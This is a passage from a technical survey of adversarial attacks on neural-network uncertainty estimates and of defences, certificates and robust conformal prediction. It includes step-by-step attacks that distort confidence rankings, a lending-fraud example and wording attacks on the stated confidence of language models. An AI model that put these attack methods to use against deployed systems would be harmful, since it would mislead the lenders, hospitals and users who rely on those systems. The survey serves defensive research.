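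*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) meets the objection more directly. It uses generalised Bayesian inference, which allows a loss function to take the place of the usual probability of the data. The loss here is the one that remains after the worst permitted perturbation. For linear regression with an L2 budget, that worst case has a simple formula:

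max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₂)²

The extra term grows with the length of w, so the robust posterior favours smaller weights, which limit the effect of a perturbation. In the experiments, this posterior was consistently more robust than the ordinary one. Deep networks have no such formula for the worst case, so a version for them would have to approximate it with an attack such as PGD. A weak attack would again make the network seem more robust than it is.

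Other work from 2025 confirms that Bayesian networks without this training remain vulnerable. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) attacked a Bayesian detector of AI-generated images and cut its accuracy by an average of 93.5% across images from five generators. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) slightly perturbed a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar characters. This caused a variational network that kept only its most certain answers to lose much of its accuracy at every threshold.

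*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational networks on attacks drawn from a probability model of the attacker. It compares this method with standard adversarial training and with an undefended Bayesian network. The tests include PGD+ and an attack that only raises entropy, so they cover the uncertainty estimate as well as the label, as Feng and colleagues had asked. However, the only images tested are MNIST digits, and several earlier defences that worked on MNIST failed on photographs.

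## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate itself, from 2018

To change a label, an attacker has to push the input across a decision boundary. Distorting the uncertainty score doesn't require this, so a smaller perturbation is often enough. Feng and colleagues used the PGD+ attack on Bayesian networks to lower uncertainty and so hide a wrong label. Other attacks leave the label unchanged and target only the score. Some of the first of these targeted a family of networks meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty without the extra computation of sampling.

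### A whole distribution from one pass

A Dirichlet-based network runs once per input and outputs a positive number αₖ for every class k. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible list of class probabilities is. If α₀ is the sum of the αₖ, the prediction is the average of that distribution:

p̄ₖ = αₖ / α₀

Each αₖ works roughly like a count of evidence for class k. The proportions between the counts give the prediction, and α₀ shows how much evidence there is in total. The usual uncertainty measures then have exact formulas. The expected entropy, for example, is

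−Σₖ (αₖ / α₀) · [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function. For whole-number counts, the bracket reduces to a sum of simple fractions. With counts of 1 and 1 it equals −1/2 for both classes, so the expected entropy is 0.5 in natural units, or 0.72 bits. Three invented cases with two classes, cat and dog, show what the counts add:

| Case | Counts | Prediction | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
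|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | 50 and 50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| No evidence | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Clear cat | 99 and 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.01 bits |

An ordinary softmax output would be the same in the first two cases, but the counts distinguish a picture that resembles both cats and dogs from one that resembles neither.

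Researchers have trained such networks in at least four ways:

- **Prior networks** learn from two datasets. On familiar pictures they learn to give a high count to the right class, and on a second, unfamiliar dataset they learn to output a count of 1 for every class.
- **Evidential networks** see only familiar data. They output an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero, and add 1 to get the count.
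- **Posterior networks** estimate how densely the training data lie around an input, so that the counts should shrink far from the data.
- **Distilled networks** learn to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that evidential training may not give faithful uncertainty estimates, although the resulting scores often rank inputs well in practice.

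### Prior networks as attack detectors

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, thought that prior networks could detect attacks that dropout had struggled to detect. Like Feinman and colleagues, they assumed that attacks push images off the manifold of natural images. A prior network can be trained to be uncertain about such images, whereas there is no way to specify how a dropout network behaves on them. An attacker must then change the predicted label while leaving several uncertainty measures unchanged, which few perturbations should be able to do.

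They compared four systems on CIFAR-10: an ordinary network, the same network with dropout, a prior network that used CIFAR-100 as its unfamiliar data, and a prior network that also learned to treat pictures attacked with the fast gradient sign method as unfamiliar. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the label and evaded the detector. When the attacker ignored the detector, ten-step attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the ordinary and dropout networks. The success rate peaked at 80% for the basic prior network and 15% for the one trained on attacked pictures.

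To model an attacker who knew about the detector, Malinin and Gales set the attack's target by taking the counts for the original picture and swapping those of the top two classes, so that 99 and 1 become 1 and 99. The label changes, but the total count, the entropy and the mutual information stay the same. With up to 100 steps, this attack produced the desired label almost every time on the ordinary network, but only 45% of the time on the basic prior network and 40% on the other. Malinin and Gales concluded that, given suitable uncertainty measures, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", though they also called for tests with stronger attacks.

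Their own figures give a reason for doubt. The budget was 40, presumably out of 255, which is five times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. An attack with that budget should almost always succeed against a network that has had little or no adversarial training, so a success rate of 45% suggests that the search got stuck. The objective is also stricter than necessary. The attacker only needs a wrong class to come first with uncertainty below the threshold, but the swap requires one particular set of counts. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on dropout had also failed because its objective was hard to optimise.

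### What certainty was worth under attack

In 2020, Kopetzki and colleagues tested all four kinds of Dirichlet-based network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tables of numerical measurements, using L2 perturbations from 0.1 to 4. Their uncertainty score was differential entropy, which is low when the Dirichlet distribution is concentrated around one list of probabilities.

They first asked whether certain answers were still likely to be right under a PGD attack on the label. Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Roughly, it takes each correct answer in turn, finds the share of correct ones among all answers at least as certain, and averages those shares. A perfect score is 100. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

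| Network | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 98.7 | 88.6 | 56.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Prior | 92.9 | 77.7 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 24.9 |
| Distilled | 97.6 | 91.8 | 78.3 | 18.1 | 0.8 |
| Evidential | 97.9 | 85.9 | 57.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

At the standard radius of 0.5, a deployer who trusted the posterior network's most certain answers would have been wrong most of the time, even though these attacks did not target uncertainty. The figures reflect both the quality of the ranking and the share of answers that are correct, so they should not be read as accuracy. A random ranking would score that share, which the attack also lowers.

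A second test avoids this problem. It mixes attacked pictures with the originals and checks whether the model is more uncertain about the attacked ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing scores 50 and a completely reversed ranking about 31. The posterior network scored 66.9 at a radius of 0.2, 42.1 at 0.5 and 31.2 at 4, so at the largest radius it was more certain about almost every attacked picture than about almost every original. This contradicts Malinin and Gales's argument, which implies that larger perturbations should take a picture further from the data and make it easier to detect. The argument did hold in one case, on readings from an electric drive, where the posterior network's detection score reached 99.0 at a radius of 4. Density is easier to estimate for a short list of measurements than for a picture.

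Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty score directly, using gradient steps to raise or lower differential entropy. The task was to tell CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers, which the networks had not been trained to classify. The posterior network scored 81.8 without an attack. At an attack radius of 0.5, this fell to 22.4 when the attack made CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar, and to 23.3 when it made SVHN images look familiar. Random guessing would score about 28 on test sets of these sizes.

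### Flag the picture or classify it?

Malinin and Gales wanted a model to flag a perturbed picture as uncertain. If an attack moves the picture into a region with no training data, the network has no basis for any answer and should report high uncertainty. Flagging the picture also seems a more modest aim than classifying it correctly.

Kopetzki and colleagues preferred that a model classify slightly perturbed pictures correctly, since people do so without hesitation. On this view, a small perturbation should change neither the label nor the uncertainty, so a model should still flag an unfamiliar object after someone has perturbed it.

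Security is another argument for their side, because if every perturbed input triggers an alarm, anyone who can perturb inputs can stop the system from answering. But the case for expecting a correct answer weakens as the perturbation grows, because the picture eventually becomes ambiguous. Kopetzki and colleagues cite a compromise by Stutz and colleagues, who trained networks on attacked pictures with labels that become less definite the further the picture is from the original. The network should then keep its answer under small perturbations and become less confident under large ones.

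### Changing the confidence and keeping every answer

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that never changes a label. It lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones:

1. Ask the network for its label and compare this with the true one.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its own label with respect to the input, and keep only the signs.
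3. If the label is right, move every value by ε against the signs, which lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every value by ε along them, which raises confidence.
4. Check the label again. If it has changed, halve ε and retry from the original picture, up to 15 times. If no size works, leave the picture as it was.

The attack moves correctly classified inputs towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified inputs away from it. In one example, the network ended up more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that an actual tank was one. Unlike an attack that tries to change the predicted label, this one can partially succeed, because each wrong answer that becomes more confident than a correct one worsens the ranking of answers by confidence.

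Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, starting with those it is most confident about, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. The next table gives their white-box results on ImageNet at a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 of the 255 steps in a colour value. The last column, calculated from each network's accuracy, gives the average risk if the network were more confident in every mistake than in any correct answer.

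| Uncertainty score | Average risk before | Average risk after | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 6.3% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Dropout with 30 passes, MobileNetV2 | 9.5% | 62.3% | 63.8% |

Every score came close to the worst possible ranking. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, nearly all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong, although its accuracy was still 77.67%.

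Ensembles held up better at smaller budgets. At a budget of 0.0005, the average risk rose to 26.9% for one ResNet-50 but only to 13.4% for the ensemble of ten. That budget is an eighth of one colour step, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase the perturbation. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values as they enter the network. For dropout at the larger budget, attacking the plain softmax output with dropout switched off did more harm than attacking the dropout entropy. A defender who tests only the attack on the entropy will therefore underestimate the risk.

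In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the target's labels and takes gradients from ten substitute ResNet-50s. At a budget of 0.005, the attack raised EfficientNet-B0's average risk from 6.9% to 18.5%. The average risk of a ResNet-50 target, which shares the substitutes' design, rose to 43.7%.

SelectiveNet has a separate output that learns when to abstain. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet. One version answered 77.8% of the test pictures and got 0.67% of those answers wrong. The attack raised that error rate to 8.29%. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all the pictures, so the highest possible error rate at that coverage is 8.30%. The attack therefore stopped the network from abstaining on nearly all the pictures it misclassifies.

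### A lender that approves only confident cases

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a company that lends only when its model predicts repayment with high confidence. Suppose the model predicts repayment for 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 will repay and 100 will default. The company lends to the 500 with the highest confidence scores. If the scores work well, perhaps 10 of those 500 default. At a profit of $1,000 on each good loan and a loss of $10,000 on each bad one, the company makes $390,000.

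If an attack moves all 100 future defaulters to the top of the ranking, the company still makes 500 loans, but 100 of them default and it loses $600,000. The model's predictions are still correct for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so monitoring overall accuracy doesn't reveal the attack, and the company finds out when borrowers stop paying.

The attack's main limitation is that the attacker must know the true labels to decide whether to raise or lower each confidence score. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions instead. An attacker might also ignore the true labels and raise confidence whenever the model recommends approval. In lending, the requirement may be even weaker than they suggest. An applicant who intends to default already knows the right label for their own case, and may not need to lower honest applicants' scores, which are beyond their control.

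### CLIP grows more certain as it fails

CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, can classify pictures into categories it never learned as labels by comparing each picture with a caption for every category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the best match. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked it on 16 datasets with a budget of 1/255. On most of them, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack each lowered both its accuracy and the entropy of its predictions. All three are designed to change the label, so the false certainty was a by-product, as in Kopetzki's experiments. On those datasets, a threshold on entropy would tend to reject ordinary pictures before attacked ones, as it did with most of Feng's Bayesian networks.

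As a remedy, Lu and colleagues retrained the part of CLIP that reads pictures. They turned its similarity scores into Dirichlet counts, using a picture's cosine similarity sₖ to the caption for class k:

αₖ = exp((sₖ + 1) / 0.07)

Their training loss has one term that pulls the attacked picture towards the right caption and another that penalises the difference between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and original pictures. Comparing softmax probabilities would miss part of the change, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, not their overall level. In the experiments, matching softmax outputs helped only slightly, while matching the Dirichlet distributions helped much more.

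Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while average clean accuracy fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. The best earlier method had a robust accuracy of 30.5% but a clean accuracy of only 49.9%. The retrained model was better calibrated under attack than competing models, and its uncertainty was again usually higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Retraining worked poorly on images unlike CLIP's original training data. On satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 42.7% to 19.3%, and robust accuracy was only 2.3%.

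Lu and colleagues tested the model with five attacks, all designed to change the labels it predicted. None was designed to keep the uncertainty low, so it is unclear whether the improved scores would hold under an attack that was.

### Does adversarial training protect the score?

Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training gave no significant protection, but they tested only one network trained this way, an EfficientNet-B0. At an attack budget of 0.0005, its average risk rose to 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version. At 0.005, the two versions did equally badly. The network is weak evidence about adversarial training as a defence, because its designers had used attacked images to improve ordinary accuracy, not to resist attacks.

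Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, examined 23 networks from RobustBench. They reasoned that any attack on uncertainty raises the uncertainty score, lowers it or does some of each, so they measured how far the score could be pushed in each direction. An overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1, and an underconfidence attack pushes all the probabilities towards equality. Neither attack needs the true label. The uncertainty span is the difference in entropy between the two results.

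At the standard budgets, the average span on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, ran from 0.34 to 0.92 for all but one of the networks. The exception had a span of 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues marked it as unreliable because its design masks gradients. On ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91, the average span ran from 1.35 to 2.27. The study did not include ordinary networks for comparison, but in the group's earlier work even small perturbations could make an ordinary network more certain about unfamiliar pictures than about any familiar one.

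Ledda and colleagues explain the result with a two-class model. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the network's output by β, adversarial training leads to an output of

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2 the output is 0.74, so the network is underconfident on clean inputs, as in the factory example. An overconfidence attack must then raise the confidence by more. An underconfidence attack is also harder, because with two classes entropy is greatest at the decision boundary, and adversarial training prevents the attacker from reaching it. Neither point holds exactly for ten or a thousand classes.

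A small span is not enough, because a network that is uncertain about everything also has one. The network with the smallest reliable span had a clean accuracy of 85.7%, but its average confidence was about 39 percentage points lower. Some networks with good robust accuracy also failed badly on pictures of new classes. One was 63.9% accurate under attack, but its chance of rating a picture of a new class as more uncertain than a familiar one fell from 84% to 35% when an attacker altered the new pictures to look familiar.

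Sournac and colleagues compared adversarial training methods in July 2026 and found that several raised robust accuracy but made uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong. This is compatible with Ledda's result, because an uncertainty score may change very little under attack and still rank some wrong answers as less uncertain than correct ones.

Sournac and colleagues' own method, evidential adversarial training, targets the ranking more directly. During training, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most distorts the logarithms of the Dirichlet counts, and the network learns to keep that distortion small. If no logarithm moves by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.8 stays above 0.65, but training does not guarantee any particular ρ. Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy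 and ranking than earlier methods, but their main comparison used AutoAttack, which does not target the uncertainty score. They also reject inputs by the entropy of the average prediction, which is the same for counts of 50 and 50 as for 1 and 1. The Dirichlet distribution therefore helps in training, but the decision to abstain does not use the total count, which is the information the distribution adds to softmax.

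Kopetzki and colleagues had already tried training directly against uncertainty attacks and found that it tended to improve protection for either familiar or unfamiliar data while weakening it for the other. They measured the results with certificates after adding random noise to the inputs. At a low noise level, a prior network trained this way provably recognised 99.2% of SVHN pictures as unfamiliar but only 1.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures as familiar. At a higher noise level, the figures were 0% and 100%. In both cases the network was labelling almost every picture the same way, which is easy to keep stable but useless for telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Training with random noise gave a better balance for three of the four kinds of network, but none was equally good at both tasks.

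### Making a system abstain too often

Raising a model's uncertainty can itself be an attack. Ledda and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge could make every case look uncertain and flood the hospital with unnecessary tests. Obadinma proposed a variant that gives each input a randomly chosen confidence. It does less harm but is harder to notice, because the resulting spread of scores looks more natural.

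The attacker can also be the model's operator. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability (2025)* shows that an operator can raise uncertainty for chosen kinds of input or groups of people, then refuse them a decision on the grounds that the model is unsure. This is hard to detect from aggregate figures. If the group makes up 2% of customers, refusing all of them lowers coverage by at most two percentage points and may not affect accuracy on the rest. An auditor would have to compare abstention rates between groups, then find a way to distinguish deliberate inflation from real uncertainty about people who are rare in the training data. Adversarial training does not help, because the operator carrying out the attack would also be responsible for applying the defence.

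### Confidence that language models state in words

Users of many commercial language models cannot see the models' internal probabilities, so they often ask for a confidence figure along with the answer. The model generates this figure as text, and no formula ties it to the probability that the answer is right. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how stable these figures are on general, medical and legal questions. Small changes to the wording, meant to preserve the meaning, lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%. They also changed many of the answers, even though they targeted only confidence. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

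The models in the study, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now several generations old, so the numbers may not apply to current models. The attacks also only lowered confidence, which means more work and delay for a deployer who sends doubtful answers to a person. Raising a model's confidence in a wrong answer would be more dangerous, and the experiments did not test how easily an attacker could do it.

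## Certificates and prediction sets that hold under attack, from 2019

A certificate proves that a model's answer to one input stays the same under every perturbation within a stated size. A better attack cannot overturn this proof, although it could lower any of the robust accuracies reported so far. Since 2019, the most widely used way to certify large networks has been to add random noise to the input.

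### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that answers by majority vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Answer with the class that wins the most votes.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote has the same winner for every altered input within an L2 distance of

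R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. R is the certified radius.

The proof works because the noisy copies of a picture and those of a slightly altered version have largely overlapping distributions, and the classifier gives a copy the same label whichever picture it came from. A class that is common in one set of copies must therefore be fairly common in the other. The vote changes fastest when the classifier's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's shift. In that worst case, a shift of length r lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Setting the two shares equal and solving for r gives the formula for R.

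With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker who moves the picture by 0.3 can reduce the winning share to 75% at worst. A shift of 0.5 can reduce it to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 could tie the vote.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings of 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 10,000 more to estimate its share of the votes. The method takes a lower confidence limit on pA, assumes that all remaining votes go to one rival, and abstains if the limit is below one half. If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies agree, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89, which lowers the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.61. A unanimous vote gives a limit of 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ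 with these settings.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, which makes the vote close and the radius small, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise added. Later methods remove the noise before classifying, and since 2022 the denoiser has often been a diffusion model. Diffusion purification uses much the same components, but its robustness fell sharply when it was tested correctly. The smoothed version can give a proof because it counts thousands of votes and certifies only the radius that the overlap argument supports.

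### What the certificate leaves out

The radius is an L2 distance, but many attacks are limited by a different measure. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested a diffusion pipeline that certified correct answers for only 7.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 1.75. The best adversarially trained network is 73.7% accurate under known attacks at 8/255. This comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because an L2 ball of that radius also contains many changes that the L∞ budget forbids. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the standard budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in recent results. Rotations and stickers usually change a picture by far more than that.

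Beyond R the certificate gives no information. The answer may change just outside the radius or may survive much larger perturbations.

A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certified a ResNet-50's answers for 70.1% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.14. The answers were both certified and correct for only 56.1% of pictures, so one certified answer in five was wrong. For a vision transformer behind a diffusion denoiser, at a radius of 0.25, three in ten were wrong. The usual measure, certified accuracy, counts only the certified answers that are correct.

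Stability and correctness are related, however. Requiring a radius of 0.75 from the ResNet-50, instead of only a clear majority, reduced the share of pictures it certified from 79% to 46% and the error rate among those from 24% to 10%. The certified radius therefore works as an uncertainty score for selective prediction. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change the true radius by at most ε, a bound that softmax confidence and dropout lack.

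A deployer who expects perturbations of up to 0.2 can have the system answer only when the certified radius of the received picture is at least 0.2. Whenever the system answers, the original picture lies within that radius, so it would have received the same answer. An attacker can still force the system to abstain, but only on pictures whose original certified radius was below 0.4 (ignoring sampling error).

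For a picture with a winning share of 90% and σ = 0.5, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can move the share only between 81% and 95%. That budget covers the smaller of the two ImageNet budgets in Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on confidence, 0.0005 per pixel value. Their larger budget, 0.005 per pixel value, allows an L2 length of 1.9. At that distance the bound allows the share to fall from 90% to below 1%, so it gives no useful protection.

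### Certified accuracy and its cost

The next table gives certified accuracies that Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) collected in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Figures in the same row may come from networks with different noise levels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
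| Training on noisy pictures (Cohen, 2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | – | – |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier (2019) | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.6% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 69.6% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 68% | 59% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% |

A denoiser misjudges the noise slightly, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it learned from. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that, after denoising, confuses the classifier most, and train on the results. Their lead of five or six points on ImageNet could be partly luck, because they tested on only 100 pictures. On CIFAR-10, a method from 2019 still does better at the two smaller radii.

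At an L2 budget of 0.5, the certified accuracy of about 63% on CIFAR-10 is not far below the 66% to 73% that Croce and Hein report for adversarially trained networks. The 63% is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while their figures are upper bounds. Achieving this certified accuracy reduces the models' clean accuracy to only 75% to 80%.

Work from 2026 has not clearly improved on the ImageNet accuracy of diffusion pipelines. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, ahead of every method in its comparison, but Sun and colleagues had already measured 34.8% for an off-the-shelf diffusion pipeline. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion pipelines but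 is less accurate on ImageNet.

A larger σ allows certification at larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 gave a certified accuracy of 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 but nothing at 1.0, which is beyond the limit of 3.2σ. With σ = 1.0, accuracy was 19.3% at a radius of 1.0 but only 32.2% at 0.5, because heavy noise obscures the image. Their system uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each input. If an attacker could change that choice, the proof would fail, so the system certifies both the choice and the answer and reports the smaller radius. After fine-tuning, it certified 45.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method of this kind. A fixed σ of 0.25 still does better at that radius, so the system benefits deployers who need to cover both small and large radii with one system.

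Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies took 14 seconds on a high-end graphics card, or 23 seconds with the second network. These times are acceptable for an audit but too long for a car's camera.

Smoothing also works on text if random edits replace the noise. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski tested a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Its certified accuracy was 84.7% when the attacker could insert one token (a word or part of a word) and 14.5% when the attacker could insert five.

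### Certificates that need no noise

Another kind of certificate relies on a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the sign of a score f decides between two classes, and f changes by at most K, called a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of L2 distance. Then the predicted class cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K from the input x. This certificate takes one run of the network and has no chance of error from sampling.

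A small enough K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid value, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give K = 1,024, so a score of 0.5 has a certified radius of only 0.0005. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep every layer's constant at 1. They use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and mix information between neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting values sideways. This let them train networks with one to two billion weights, while most earlier designs had 32 million or fewer. The largest has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Smoothing reached 56.1% with a much smaller network, but needed 2,000 runs per picture.

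Verification by bound propagation follows a range of inputs through the network. If each pixel value can vary by 8/255, simple arithmetic gives lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* counts an input as certified only when the lower bound on the true class's lead over every other class is positive. Unlike smoothing, bound propagation handles L∞ budgets directly. Its weakness is that simple bounds treat related values as independent. For example, a − a is always zero, but if a lies between −1 and 1, simple bounds put a − a between −2 and 2. These errors grow from layer to layer, so developers have to train networks specifically to keep the bounds tight. Sun and colleagues also note that these methods scale poorly to large models.

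### From a calibration set to a set of labels

A certificate says whether one answer is stable. Conformal prediction gives a different kind of assurance, a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A large set signals that the model is uncertain. The method works with any classifier and needs labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration set:

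1. Choose a score S(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. This is the threshold τ.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most τ.

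Suppose nine calibration pictures have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95, and the target is 80%. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so τ is the eighth score, 0.70. If the model gives a new picture probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.15 for fox, the scores are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.85, and the set contains cat and dog. If the model gives cat a probability of 0.97, the set contains only cat.

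The guarantee holds because the new picture comes from the same source as the other nine, so the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It is therefore among the lowest eight at least 80% of the time. The model doesn't need to be accurate or calibrated, because a poor model just produces larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over inputs, so coverage could be 95% for common classes and far lower for a rare one.

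An attack breaks the argument because the attacked picture no longer comes from the same source as the calibration pictures. If the attacker lowers cat's probability to 0.02 and raises dog's to 0.97, the score for cat is 0.98, well above the threshold, so the output is the single label dog, which wrongly suggests certainty. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, attacked standard conformal prediction on CIFAR-10 and found that coverage dropped to nearly zero even for very small perturbations.

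### Raising the threshold

Asaf Gendler and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021 that uses the mathematics of smoothing. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, set out the method. It first averages the score over noisy copies of the input, then applies the inverse normal function:

S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( average of S(x + noise, y) )

As with the vote, overlap between the clouds limits how fast this average can change. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, so an attacker with a budget of ε can raise the true label's score by at most ε/σ. The defender computes τ from clean calibration pictures as usual, then raises it by ε/σ. If the true label's score on the clean picture was at or below the old threshold, its score after any permitted attack is at or below the new one, so the label stays in the set. Coverage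 therefore remains at least 1 − α.

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.125, the increase is 0.25. A threshold of 0.90 on the original scale is 1.28 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Adding 0.25 gives 1.53, which converts back to about 0.94. A label now enters the set if its average probability is at least 6%, instead of 10%. Since the average probabilities sum to 1, this raises the maximum set size from ten labels to fifteen, which shows how protection against attacks makes sets larger.

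### The missing sampling error

The proof assumes that the defender knows the exact average over all possible noise, but in practice the defender estimates it from a limited number of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues pointed out that the original method did not allow for the error in this estimate, so its guarantee did not hold. Bounding the error separately for each calibration example can leave little confidence in the threshold, which depends on all the examples together. With 10,000 examples and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the confidence that all the bounds hold could be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

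Yan and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the sampled average itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores as long as calibration and test pictures go through the same procedure, so the calibration step needs no error bound. Only the new picture does, once for its clean version and once for its attacked version. If each bound may fail with probability β, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance for N copies of

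b = √( −ln β / 2N )

and a label with sampled score Ŝ enters the set if

Ŝ − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ )

The defender also raises the coverage target by 2β to pay for the two possible failures.

This repair can make the sets useless by including every label. With β = 0.001 and 256 copies, b is 0.116. If τ is 0.90, τ + b exceeds 1, the highest possible score, so every label enters the set. With 10,000 copies, b falls to 0.019 and the cut-off in the example becomes 0.97, compared with 0.94 when the average is known exactly.

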